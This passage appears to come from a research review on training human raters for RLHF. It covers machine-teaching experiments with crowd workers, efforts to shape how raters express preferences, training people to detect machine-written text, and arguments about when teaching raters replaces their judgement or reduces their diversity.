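The researchers set three tasks. In one, workers told apart two made-up insect species: the Vespula, whose head is large and contrasts with its body, and the Weevil, whose head is small and similar in colour to its body. The other two tasks used photographs of butterflies and woodpeckers. Workers saw one image at a time, guessed its label and then saw the correct one. After the lesson, they took a test on new images without feedback. The test had 10 images in the insect and butterfly tasks and 16 in the woodpecker task. Everyone received a fixed fee, and the best 10% of each group earned a bonus.

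Some workers had no lesson. The others learned from STRICT, from random examples, or from a set-cover teacher, which picks examples for a learner who drops a rule as soon as one example contradicts it. Lessons also varied in length. The insect task had 780 workers in 13 groups of 60. That would fit one untaught group and three teachers with four lesson lengths each.

The table gives p-values for comparisons of STRICT with each alternative. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.

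| Task | Workers | Against no teaching | Against random | Against set cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up insects | 780 | below 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Butterflies and moths | 300 | 0.01 | none given | none given |
| Woodpeckers | 520 | below 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.002 |

Workers taught by STRICT made fewer test errors than untaught workers in all three tasks, and longer lessons helped more. The p-values don't measure how large the gains were. If individual scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points, which is plausible for a ten-question test, a p-value of 0.001 on the insect task would require a gain of roughly 10 points.

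Teaching was likely to help with the insects, because the researchers invented the species so that nobody would know them. Untaught workers could only guess which was which, so almost any labelled examples would have helped. But people already have some idea of how a butterfly differs from a moth, just as raters already have ideas about what makes a good answer. The evidence for teaching was weakest on the butterfly and moth task, although that task also had the fewest workers.

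The evidence that choosing the examples helped is weaker. STRICT's workers did better on average than those who saw random examples in every task, but the difference was barely significant at the 0.05 level for the insects and not significant for the woodpeckers. Singla and colleagues compared group averages, pairing groups that had lessons of the same length. If there were four lengths, each p-value was calculated from only four differences, however many workers took part. These differences aren't fully independent, because a longer STRICT lesson starts with the same images as a shorter one. The trial also tested only one STRICT sequence per task, and a different set of butterfly photographs might have produced a better or worse one.

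Choosing examples also takes labeling work. The butterfly lessons relied on up to 9,600 labels from earlier workers. If the chosen examples let each new worker skip ten random ones, a developer would have to teach up to 960 workers to make up for those labels.

### Why STRICT starts with easy images

STRICT's lessons began with images that were easy to classify and moved on to harder ones. This order follows from how the learner model uses margins, not from an explicit rule.

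Suppose that workers hold one of two wrong rules, in equal numbers. One rule swaps the two species and fails on every image. The other fails only on the quarter of images that are borderline. With α at 2, a clear image contradicts the reversed rule by a margin of 1 and leaves it with 12% of its weight. A borderline image contradicts both rules, but by a margin of only 0.4, so each keeps 31%. STRICT scores an image by multiplying the weight each rule loses by that rule's error rate, then adding the results. The clear image scores 0.88 and the borderline one 0.86, so STRICT shows the clear image first. After that, the reversed rule has little weight left to lose. A second clear image would add only 0.10, while a borderline one would add 0.25, so STRICT shows the harder, borderline image next.

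The set-cover teacher does not account for margins, so it would score the borderline image at 1.25 and the clear one at 1.00, and show the borderline one first. In the trials, it also started with hard images. After it incorrectly calculated that the worker had learned the target, it chose the remaining images at random.

Singla and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Basu and Christensen as evidence that people learn better when lessons get harder as they go. Their trials can't confirm this because no group saw STRICT's images in a shuffled order. STRICT may have beaten set cover because of the images it picked, their order, or both. The cause matters in practice because a developer could sort random examples from easy to hard without a list of hypotheses.

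### Choosing compared with explaining

*Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) tested random and chosen examples, both with and without explanations. The lessons used photographs of five butterfly species, retinal scans with three possible diagnoses, and three handwritten Chinese characters. About 40 Mechanical Turk workers took each version of each lesson, which showed 20 images, and were then tested on 20 others.

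Each explanation was a heat map laid over the image to show the parts that mattered, such as the black band that distinguishes a Viceroy butterfly. A neural network trained on the labelled images produced the maps, so no expert had to draw them. To choose the examples shown with explanations, the researchers extended STRICT into an algorithm called EXPLAIN. It gives priority to images with sharply focused heat maps, and to typical images of each class because STRICT tended to pick odd ones. The table gives average test scores.

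| Task | Random, labels only | Random, explained | STRICT, labels only | EXPLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65.2% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Retinal scans | 51.1% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| Chinese characters | 47.1% | 58.9% | 51.9% | 46.4% |
| Characters, second trial | | | 53.1% | 65.4% |

If scores again varied between people by about 20 points, the margin of error on a difference between two groups of 40 is about 9 points, so choosing examples made no clear difference on the butterflies. On the retinal scans, it raised scores by 14 points without explanations and 10 with them. On the characters, it raised scores by 5 points without explanations, which could be chance, and lowered them by 13 with explanations. Adding explanations to random examples raised scores by 2 points on the butterflies and 12 on each of the other tasks. Explanations were therefore safer than selection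 in this experiment, although using both gave the best result on the scans. The experiment had no untaught group, but guessing would have scored 20% on the butterflies and 33% on the other two tasks.

The failure on the Chinese characters seems to come from one image. EXPLAIN's fourth example was an unusual handwritten version of the character for "grass", which looked very different from the "grass" just before it. Nearly everyone guessed wrong, and in the final test these workers did worse on that character. Mac Aodha and colleagues point out that random teaching gives every learner a different sequence, so a confusing image affects only some of them. This matters for preference labels because a flaw in one fixed lesson gives every rater the same systematic error, while mistakes from random lessons partly cancel out across raters.

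The teacher's map of which characters look alike was also wrong. It came from the neural network, which avoids the need to collect people's labels but may not match what people see. For a second trial, 51 workers sorted the characters by appearance, and the researchers built a new map from their groupings. The researchers also checked all 717 explanations by hand and marked 589 as good. With both changes, EXPLAIN's average rose from 46% to 65%.

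That is 6 or 7 points above random examples with explanations, but the difference is within the margin of error, and the random groups came from the earlier trial. It also isn't clear whether the improvement came from correcting the map or from checking the explanations by hand. STRICT used the corrected map without explanations and improved by only about one point, so checking the explanations may have helped more.

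### Learners with limited memory

Zhou and colleagues tested their teacher for forgetful learners on 58 people, whom they call crowdsourcing workers although all were graduate students with some background in machine learning. Thirty learned to tell wild cats from domestic ones, and 28 did the same for the dog family.

To estimate how fast each student forgot, the researchers showed them between two and nine pictures for a few seconds, shuffled the pictures, and asked for the original order. Someone who could restore the order of five pictures on average got a memory parameter β of 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. The adaptive teacher then showed 20, 30 or 40 images, more to students with better memories. The three other teachers always showed 30. One picked images at random, one assumed a learner without memory, and one picked the images with the largest expected reduction in the student's errors. Every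 student then labelled 100 test images.

The adaptive teacher did best in both tasks and was the only one with a positive gain on the cats. But the researchers defined gain as a student's test score minus the same student's score on teaching images seen for the first time, so it depends on how hard the teaching images were. If a student gets 60% of a teacher's hard images right and then scores 70% on the test, the gain is 10 points. If the teacher had picked easier images and the student had got 75% of them right, the same test score would give a gain of −5 points.

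The groups were also very small, since four teachers split about 30 students in each task, leaving seven or eight each. Even if the students' gains had a standard deviation of only 10 points, the margin of error on the difference between two teachers would be about 12 points. Zhou and colleagues report no significance tests. Their trial therefore adds little evidence that modelling memory helps. How well someone remembers the order of some pictures for a few seconds may also be a poor predictor of how long they remember a rule.

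*Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (Patil, Zhu and colleagues, 2014) models a learner with limited memory, who classifies a new item by recalling a few similar examples, partly at random, rather than by applying a rule. This randomness lowers accuracy when categories overlap. Suppose that 70% of items of a certain kind belong to category A and 30% to B. Always answering A is the best policy, and is right 70% of the time. Someone who recalls a single example and copies its label will answer A only 70% of the time, and will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

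A teacher can fix this by leaving out the exceptions. If every example of that kind in the lesson belongs to A, even a person who recalls only one will always answer A, and accuracy rises to 70%. Such a lesson is idealised because it shows the categories as tidier than they are. Patil and colleagues compared idealised lessons with ordinary samples in an experiment with people, and found that the machine teacher's choices worked better the more closely its learner model matched how people learn. According to a reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the work, the best teacher assumed that people can recall only a few examples.

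That result supports the assumption about memory more directly than Zhou and colleagues' trial does. It also gives a reason to expect random samples to teach poorly, because they contain exceptions in their natural proportion.

### Lessons about text

Among these experiments, the closest match to preference labeling is a study of when to trust an AI system, because its participants also read text. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) gave 150 Mechanical Turk workers passages from Wikipedia, each with a question. Workers could answer the question themselves or press a button to let an AI system answer. The researchers had set up the system to be always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others, and workers had to learn which topics were which.

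One group of 50 workers had a lesson of nine questions. An algorithm picked the questions one at a time, always adding the one predicted to most reduce the mistakes that a worker and the AI system would make together. After each question, workers saw the right answer, the AI system's answer, two contrasting passages and some words typical of the topic, then wrote down a rule of their own. A second group learned from questions picked by LIME, a method that estimates which words drive a model's output. The third group had no lesson but could see the AI system's answer before deciding whether to use it. All three groups then answered 15 questions, and their answers were scored from 0 to 100 by how much the wording overlapped with the right answers.

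The groups averaged 58.2 with the algorithm's lesson, 52.9 with LIME's and 57.6 without a lesson. The untaught workers had extra information during the test, so their similar score doesn't show that the lesson was useless. The 5-point lead over LIME may not come from the choice of questions, because the LIME group saw no contrasting passages or typical words, and it tried to answer only half of its 18 examples and just looked at the rest.

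Half of the workers taught by the algorithm wrote accurate rules, such as that the AI system is bad at a particular topic, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group. Those who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8, while the others scored 53.5. Ability probably explains part of that difference, since careful readers would tend to write better rules and answer more questions correctly.

People who knew the right rule did not always use it. Workers with accurate rules scored 53 on the questions they handed over to the AI system. They would have scored 100 on those questions if they had handed over only the ones on topics where the system was always right. The system's score across the whole test was 47, so the workers were only a little better than chance at choosing when to press the button, even with their own written rules on the screen beside the question. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that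 some pressed it to save typing when they expected the system to agree with them. A rater who can state the target hypothesis after a lesson may likewise keep choosing by habit.

The study had no group taught with random questions, but the researchers did compare random and chosen examples using simulated learners, who had to decide when to rely on an image classifier. Untaught learners got 91.0% of images right, those taught with eight random examples got 95.3%, and those taught with eight chosen examples got 96.4%. Random examples therefore produced about four fifths of the improvement that chosen ones did. The simulated learners matched the teacher's model of a learner exactly, which should favour the chosen examples.

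Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, taught people to find hard-to-find information on the web, a skill that raters often need. They compared five kinds of training, and examples of how an expert had solved such problems beat the others on nearly every measure. No algorithm selected the examples. The finding suggests that an example should show how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. Raters who miss errors probably need such worked solutions more than a well-chosen series of labels.

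### From known answers to preferences

The correct label for a photograph of a moth doesn't depend on the worker's opinion, so a higher test score means that the worker is classifying more accurately. With preferences, a rater who agrees more often with the teacher's labels may be judging better, or may have learned to predict what the teacher wants. A bonus for high scores, which Singla and Zhou both offered, rewards either one. Workers sorting woodpeckers have no opinions about what the labels should be, so these experiments can't show how teaching affects a rater who disagrees with the lesson.

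The retinal scan experiment is the best guide to teaching comparisons that an expert can settle, such as which of two pieces of medical advice is better. The workers started with little knowledge, specialists had supplied the labels, and chosen examples helped most on this task. But the workers could see everything they needed in the scan. A rater comparing two answers may have to look up a date or run some code, and a heat map over the text can't provide the result.

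Idealised lessons can make a reward model exaggerate a preference, a risk that doesn't arise when the goal is to name a species. Suppose that 70% of careful judges prefer output A to output B. A reward model trained on their choices learns a reward gap of 0.85 between the two. If a lesson leaves out every example in which B's qualities won, raters may choose A 95% of the time, and the gap becomes 2.94. The raters' accuracy, measured against the majority's choice, rises from 70% to 95%. But the reward model no longer treats the comparison as close, and its training data don't show that 30% of careful judges preferred B.

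An average score also doesn't show whether the remaining errors are random or systematic, which matters a great deal for a reward model. Mac Aodha and colleagues examined which scans people confused and found that most remaining mistakes were between healthy eyes and eyes with macular edema, a swelling of the retina. They mention better training data for image models as one reason to teach workers but, like Singla and Zhou, they tested the workers and didn't train a model on the labels that taught workers produced.

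## Experiments that train people who give preferences

People who give preferences may already hold a view that a lesson could change, unlike workers who sort photographs of moths. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues trained such people and fitted a reward function to their labels in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised April 2026).

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people choose so that their choices would fit an existing formula, whereas researchers usually look for a formula that fits the choices people already make. This aim was narrower than improving people's judgement.

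### Three interventions in a delivery game

In Knox and colleagues' delivery game, a trip ends when the van reaches either the destination, which earns 50 points, or a sheep, which loses 50. The van also loses 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick, gains 1 for a coin, and loses 1 for a roadblock. All participants learned these values and then compared clips of the game, each up to three moves long. The researchers tried to get people to choose either by partial return (the points collected within the clip) or by regret (the points lost compared with the best possible driving).

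In the on-screen experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return beside it, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw no figures. Each person judged 35 to 50 pairs, and nobody told them to use the figures. A developer couldn't show these figures in practice, because calculating them requires the reward that the algorithm is meant to learn.

The training experiment had three groups of 10 people, and each person judged 50 pairs of clips. The control group learned only the game. The partial-return group also learned to calculate a clip's "score so far", practised on three clips, and judged six pairs in whatever way they liked. The researchers then told them to choose the clip with the higher score, showed them a worked example, and gave them six pairs, with feedback and an explanation after each. They then warned the group about how not to choose, such as picking a clip because the van looks likely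 to do well later, and gave them six more pairs with feedback. The regret group went through the same steps with the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. If two clips start on the same square and luck plays no part, the clip with the higher biggest possible final score has the lower regret.

In the wording experiment, which had nine people per group, only the question differed between groups. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial-return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A follow-up with 10 people per group added tunnels that send the van to a random other tunnel. This randomness makes regret differ from change in expected return. The question for change in expected return was "Which path do you prefer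 to start with?"

The researchers measured conformity, the share of choices that match what someone applying the target rule without mistakes would choose. Clips can tie, so guessing would match less than half the time. The researchers also measured the quality of the learned reward. They fitted a reward to the labels under the target formula, worked out the best driving for that reward, and scored the driving with the game's real points. They repeated this on many subsets of the labels and counted how often the driving was near-optimal, meaning its score was more than 90% of the way from that of random driving to the best possible.

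| Intervention | Target | Conformity, control | Conformity, intervention | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | better |
| Figures on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | better |
| Wording | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | better |
| Wording | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | better |
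| Wording, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | better |
| Wording, with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | mixed |

### How far people's choices moved

Showing figures on the screen had the largest effect, a gain of 27 points for partial return and 20 for regret. Part of that gain may come from differences in the clips each group saw. A second round of data collection added pairs in which one clip ended early, and these made up 46% of the pairs in the partial-return group and 41% in the regret group, but only 21% in the control group. If the conformity scores cover both rounds, giving every group the same mix of pairs would have raised the control group to at most about 65% for partial return and 67% for regret, which still leaves gains of about 9 or 10 points.

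Training raised conformity by 22 points for partial return and 7 for regret. Untrained people already followed regret in more than two thirds of their choices, so the training had less to change. Both gains were statistically significant in the researchers' tests, but those tests assumed that the nearly 500 labels in each group were independent, even though only ten people produced them. If people's conformity rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error on a difference between two groups of ten is about 9 points, which is larger than the gain for regret but well below the gain for partial return.

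The researchers also replaced participants who scored poorly on a quiz about the game or who preferred a clip that ended on a sheep. They removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group and only 1 of 11 from the regret group. These removals probably made the gain for regret look smaller than it was, because the control group lost its most confused members. The difference between the groups also suggests that the regret lesson taught people the game itself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that better knowledge of the game can't explain their results, since a group that merely understood it better should have matched both rules better, and no group did. That argument works well for partial return but less well for regret, where the effect is small.

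The training groups also answered a different question from the control group. After the lesson, the partial-return group answered "which path has the highest score so far?", which refers to the calculation they had just practised. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of the lesson and the new question. No group had the lesson followed by the ordinary question, so we don't know how much of the 22 points would have remained with that question. Even though people in the partial-return group had practised the calculation and were asked for its result, their answers differed from it a quarter of the time.

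The experiment tests teaching by chosen examples only indirectly, because the lesson mostly taught a calculation. The researchers did pick the practice pairs by hand, from maps they didn't use later. They included ties, pairs on which partial return and regret agree, and pairs on which the two disagree. These last pairs are diagnostic comparisons, the kind a teaching algorithm would select. But no group practised on random pairs, so the experiment can't show whether the choice of pairs mattered.

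Changing the question moved people about 10 points towards partial return and had no clear effect on regret. The researchers removed 33 of 60 participants in this experiment, and kept only nine per group because they couldn't find a tenth in the regret group who passed the checks. In the game with tunnels, neither new question moved people significantly towards its target, and the one meant to promote change in expected return moved them significantly towards regret instead. The researchers had chosen the questions in the main wording experiment by proposing candidates and voting on them, which is evidently an unreliable way to predict how participants will interpret a question.

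### Why more conformity produced a worse reward

People trained in partial return followed it far more closely than the control group did, yet the reward fitted to their labels led to near-optimal driving less often. The explanation lies in what partial return can reveal about a reward. Suppose we add the same constant c to the reward for every move. The gap between clips A and B, which have $n_A$ and $n_B$ moves, becomes

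$$\sum_{t\in A}(r_t+c)-\sum_{t\in B}(r_t+c)=\Big(\sum_{t\in A}r_t-\sum_{t\in B}r_t\Big)+c\,(n_A-n_B)$$

When both clips have three moves, the last term is zero, so c disappears. The labels then fit a reward of −1 per move and a reward of +1 per move equally well, even though the two rewards call for very different driving. With −1 per move, the van should head for the destination, but with +1 it gets the highest total reward by never arriving.

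Only pairs in which one clip ends before the other can determine the constant. Knox and colleagues had found that the method needs some such pairs where the shorter clip ends at the destination and some where it ends at the sheep, and they had picked these pairs by hand. The on-screen experiment also used hand-picked pairs. For the training experiment, the researchers generated clips from random moves, to resemble ordinary data collection. One clip ended early in 72 of the 500 pairs, but apparently too few of those clips ended at the destination.

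Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this explanation by adding 50 pairs in which one clip reached the destination early, with labels calculated from the real points. Rewards fitted under partial return then produced near-optimal driving more often for every group. They conclude that the missing pairs at least partly explain the failure.

The missing pairs handicapped the control group too, so they don't explain why trained people's labels did worse than untrained people's. The training probably did harm by removing information from the labels. Someone who follows partial return rates two moves towards the destination and two moves away from it as equal, so the label contains no information about direction. An untrained person usually picks the clip that gets closer. That choice is a mistake under partial return, but the algorithm can learn from it which way to drive. Labels from the regret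 group also produced good driving when the researchers fitted them with the partial-return formula. This is consistent with the explanation, though they left the point for later work.

Conversely, the reward improved with the question about decision-making, although conformity with regret did not change. That improvement may be noise, because the researchers compared the rewards by reading curves and ran no statistical test. They also conclude that all the training led to better rewards, but their table of results contradicts this for partial return. A developer can't rely on conformity instead of checking the reward. Before teaching raters any rule, it would be worth simulating raters who follow it perfectly, on the comparisons that real raters will see, to find out whether their labels would be enough to train a good reward.

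### Training people to judge text

Comparing two chatbot answers doesn't require calculating regret. Experiments on text are closer to that task, but they concern a different skill, telling whether a person or a machine wrote a passage. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) first tested untrained workers on Mechanical Turk. Each read five stories, news articles or recipes, some written by people and some by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. The workers were right 49.9% of the time, the same as guessing, and called about two thirds of the passages human. Their explanations mentioned spelling, style and tone nearly twice as often as content, and some gave the same feature as a reason for opposite verdicts.

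Clark and colleagues then tried three short kinds of training on 1,170 new workers, 130 for each method and kind of text:

- Instructions told workers to look for repetition and factual errors and warned that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them.
- Examples gave them three practice passages. After each guess, they saw the right answer and a short explanation.
- Paired comparisons used the same three passages, each next to a passage from the other source with the same opening, and asked which one the machine had written.

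Accuracy rose with all three kinds of training, but only the examples raised it significantly overall, and only to 55%. They raised accuracy by 8.6 points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news, though none of these gains was significant on its own. Clark and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose most for stories because the examples corrected a belief that machines can't write creatively. If so, much of what people learned was what to expect from a machine, and three examples may be enough to teach that.

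Synced (2021), a news site, also reports that workers trained with examples or paired comparisons caught the largest share of the machine-written passages. That doesn't necessarily mean they judged better. Untrained workers caught about a third of these passages because they called only about a third of all passages machine-written. Someone who says "machine" at random half the time would catch half of them but still be right only half the time. Similarly, a rater who learns to suspect long answers could catch more bad ones but also reject more good ones.

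Paired comparisons look most like preference labelling, but they did no better than single examples. They also cost the most, at $2.25 per worker, compared with $1.75 for examples and $1.25 for instructions. However, the test showed one passage at a time, so workers who had practised on pairs had to judge without the second text they had learned to rely on. Showing a comparison text during the job may help more. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, 2021) reports that English teachers could tell machine-written stories from human ones but crowd workers could not. The workers' ratings improved when they saw the two kinds side by side.

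Feedback can also teach people when to trust their own judgments. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants saw pairs of texts, picked the one they thought a person had written and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Only one group received feedback. Average confidence was similar in the two groups, at 4.2 and 4.3. Without feedback, each extra point of confidence went with a drop of about 13% in the odds of being right, and people who were completely certain did worse than chance. With feedback, the most confident answers were much more often correct.

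This matters for developers who give more weight to labels that raters feel sure about. Huang and colleagues got useful information from raters' confidence reports, but on this task, weighting by confidence would have favoured the worst answers from people who received no feedback. A short round of feedback might therefore be worthwhile because it improves confidence reports, even if the labels improve little.

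A brief search found no trials from 2025 or 2026 in which an algorithm chose the teaching examples for people who judge language-model outputs. Recent work on raters focuses more on the interfaces they use. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, compares six interfaces by how they sample, transform and display outputs, let people explore them, and record feedback. These criteria don't include rater training. One of the six, DxHF, uses a language model to split two answers into separate claims and links the claims that correspond, so a rater can compare them one by one.

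This resembles the figures beside the van clips, and it suits raters who would miss an error in a long answer, because they don't have to learn how to find the claims. But DxHF shows claims more faintly the less relevant they are to the request, and a rater may overlook a faint claim that contains the decisive error. The display's designer therefore influences the labels, as a teacher does, though raters may be less aware of the designer's influence.

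### Does teaching correct preferences or replace them?

Unlike the question of who wrote a passage, many comparisons between chatbot responses have no factually correct answer. The objection to teaching raters on these comparisons is that it replaces their preferences with the teacher's. Raters would agree more often and their labels would look less noisy, but the labels would contain less information about the raters' own preferences, which RLHF is meant to collect.

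Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how a person turns their underlying reward into a choice, not the reward itself. This is plausible by analogy with voting. A voter who switches from naming one candidate to ranking them all has learned a new way to express an opinion, which may itself be unchanged. The result can be more informative if whoever counts the votes knows the new rules.

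Their experiments can't confirm the reply, however, because the researchers fixed the reward so that they could measure everything else, and taught it to the participants. Everyone learned that a sheep takes away 50 points and a coin adds 1. Nobody came with a view of a coin's value that the training could override, and the researchers didn't ask for one before or after.

One result bears on the objection. After the experiment, the researchers reminded trained participants of the rule they had learned and asked how often they had agreed with it, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return, a gap too large to attribute to chance even with ten people in each group. Despite this difference in agreement, the two groups followed their rules about equally closely, with conformity of 75.4% for regret and 75.5% for partial return.

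This doesn't refute the reply, because a voter can dislike a ballot and still fill it in honestly. But it does mean that a teacher can't tell from raters' obedience whether they accept the lesson. The partial-return group's labels also stopped being preferences in the ordinary sense, since the participants were reporting which number was larger. An algorithm can infer a reward from such reports only if it assumes the rule that people learned and has comparisons that determine the reward. The comparisons in this experiment did not determine it.

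The reply has a more serious limit for chatbots. When raters compare two complete answers to one request, partial return and regret make the same prediction, so a lesson that separates them has no use. Developers would instead want to teach lessons such as "put accuracy before length". In a linear rule, that lesson changes the weights on accuracy and length, and those weights are the reward. The reply defends only teaching that leaves the reward unchanged, so it doesn't cover such lessons. Developers would have to justify them by showing that the new weights are better, either because a fact or an expert supports them or because the rater would endorse them on reflection.

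Some raters may have no settled weights to protect. Ghafouri and colleagues found people who rated near-identical answers very differently, and Wu found that most raters defended choices they hadn't made. If people form a preference while answering the question, they have no earlier preference for a lesson to override and no underlying reward for it to leave alone, which weakens the objection and the reply equally. In that case, the lesson helps create the preference, and the teacher is partly responsible for it.

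Wu proposes asking raters to state their criteria before they choose. This would also let a teacher correct raters by their own standards. If a rater says accuracy matters most but keeps choosing the longer, less accurate answer, correcting them is hard to describe as overriding their preferences. It would be easier to describe it that way if the rater had said warmth matters most. Stated criteria don't prove which rule a rater uses, but they provide a starting point that doesn't come from the teacher.

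A fairly cheap experiment could test whether a lesson corrects raters' errors or replaces their preferences. Raters would label a set of comparisons, take the lesson and label the set again. A week later, they would see the comparisons they had labeled differently, without knowing which label came first, and choose once more with plenty of time, no bonus and the plain question "Which do you prefer?" If the lesson corrected their errors, they should mostly side with their later labels. A group that had no lesson would show how often people do so anyway. Ordinary checks on the reward model probably wouldn't distinguish correction from replacement, because Wu found that reward models learned swapped preferences without visible change in the standard measures.

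### When a developer may teach raters

Whether teaching raters goes too far also depends on why the developer wants their preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Raters in the extension role stand in for the developers and judge as the developers would if they had the time. Raters in the evidence role provide independent information about a fact or about what a community thinks. Raters in the authority role have a right to help decide how the system behaves, because they represent the people it affects.

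Coyne assigns a role to each of the questions below. The last two columns apply his argument to teaching.

| Question | Role | What can show that a label is wrong | Teaching that fits the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this dose of medicine correct? | Evidence about a fact | The fact | How to check a dose, with worked examples |
| Is this phrase from a song offensive? | Evidence about a community's views | A survey of the community | What the question means, but no verdicts |
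| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension | The developer | The developer's own verdicts |
| Should it take a side on a disputed election? | Authority | Nobody outside the group of raters | Background information, but no verdicts |

Training raters to match a company's labels is not a problem if their job is to apply the company's preferences rather than their own. For example, a company that wants its chatbot to sound neutral may show raters a hundred comparisons with its own labels and correct raters who disagree. In an early RLHF project, Ziegler and colleagues gave raters about 100 example comparisons from the researchers. OpenAI wrote that it was aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to its researchers' preferences.

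Coyne argues that when raters' judgements are treated as having authority, calibrating the raters with worked examples undermines the independence that gives those judgements their standing. A legislature whose members had to practise until they voted as the government wished would give a law no legitimacy. Some preparation still seems compatible with the role. Jurors hear evidence before they decide, and a rater who doesn't know what a chatbot's refusal would mean for users can't represent anyone well. Preparation can include information about the options but not a verdict on them, though the distinction isn't sharp, because choosing which information to show can suggest a verdict.

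A rater can help measure a community's views by predicting what other people would find offensive, or by giving their own opinion as part of a representative sample. Teaching raters with feedback from surveys can improve their predictions, but it would spoil the sample, because members who learn the majority's answer and adopt it no longer provide independent evidence of what the community thinks.

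An ordinary preference label can combine a judgment of fact with an expression of taste. Suppose one answer gives the right dose in a curt tone and the other gives a wrong dose kindly. A rater who records which is better is judging both the dose and the tone, and a lesson about doses could easily teach the rater that taste doesn't count. Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate qualities. A teacher following this advice would ask about accuracy and tone in two questions, and would give examples and feedback only on accuracy unless the developer openly wants its own style. This requires more questions per comparison, and someone still has to decide how much each question counts in the reward.

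Coyne also points out that instructions rarely tell raters which role they have. OpenAI asked its raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but this doesn't specify whose idea of harm they should apply. Some disagreement that developers treat as error may come from raters answering different questions. People seem to adjust to the role they think they have. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their choices when they believed the choices would train an AI system, and sometimes set aside their own judgement to teach it a norm. Telling raters their role could remove some disagreement without changing anyone's values, and a developer could try that before teaching them which answers are good.

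### What is lost when raters agree

Teaching can do harm even when every rater improves. Suppose three raters each judge correctly 70% of the time and err independently. Their majority vote is right 78% of the time. Now a lesson gives all three the same rule, which is right 75% of the time, and they follow it exactly. They all make the same mistakes, so the majority is also right 75% of the time, a loss of 3 points even though each rater has gained 5. With five raters, the majority starts at 84% and loses 9 points. The lesson harms a reward model in the same way, because it replaces the raters' random errors with a systematic one.

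Teaching raters how to check a claim can improve each of them without making them all judge alike, because they still check different things and notice different errors. Teaching them fixed verdicts or simple rules of thumb is more likely to make them judge alike. Giving different raters different examples would also help keep their judgments varied.

Diversity also matters when raters judge what causes harm, because, as Coyne notes, people in different situations notice different harms. Coyne argues that a varied group of raters is valuable for this even if it doesn't mirror the population. Suppose one rater in ten recognises a phrase as a slur. A panel of ten then has a 65% chance of including at least one such rater. If the teacher treats the majority's labels as correct, the teacher will tell the raters who recognise the slur that they are mistaken, and that chance will fall towards zero.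 If the teacher instead asks those raters to explain the phrase and puts their explanation into the lesson, nearly every rater could learn to recognise it.

To test whether a lesson makes raters more alike, experiments would have to compare how groups of raters differ before and after it. Measuring accuracy alone won't show this. Clark and colleagues' training provides only a little evidence. According to Synced, agreement between workers stayed low after all three kinds of training, so these brief lessons didn't make people uniform. But three examples are a weak lesson, and one strong enough to improve labels much more might also reduce the differences between raters more.

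Whoever controls the teaching set therefore controls the reference standard. Outsiders can check the labels on factual questions, but Coyne thinks the company has a good claim to decide questions of style, because the chatbot speaks in its name. He worries that a developer could keep control while appearing to hand it over, for instance by training raters to reproduce its own verdicts and then describing the result as what people prefer. The raters would then seem partly responsible for the chatbot's behaviour, though the developer would still be fully responsible. Publishing the teaching set and a record of who labelled it would make the developer's control harder to hide.

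On contested questions, a developer could also have a representative group of the public deliberate and label the teaching set, and paid raters would learn from those labels. This would adapt Collective Constitutional AI, a method Coyne describes in which such a group chooses the principles and a language model applies them. The raters would then apply the public's judgement to new examples instead of the company's, and teaching them to agree with it would be legitimate for the same reason that a company may teach its own style. Where the public group split 60 to 40, the teaching set would have to record the split, which a lesson built on single correct answers cannot do.

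## Rater training in AI labelling and in other professions

AI developers have trained raters since at least 2019, mostly with examples that researchers picked by hand. They have published a good deal about their procedures but little evidence that the training works, because they had no comparable group of untrained raters. Psychologists have run controlled trials of rater training, but on people who appraise employees and trainees.

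### How developers prepare raters

Ziegler and colleagues gave raters about 100 example comparisons for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Even so, the raters and researchers agreed on the best of four outputs only 38% to 46% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 25% for guessing. The raters seemed to be judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind.

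In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid this by working with raters much more closely. The raters compared summaries of posts from the website Reddit:

1. The researchers judged many comparisons themselves, discussed disagreements with a few raters, and then wrote the instructions.
2. New raters did a paid training round on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.
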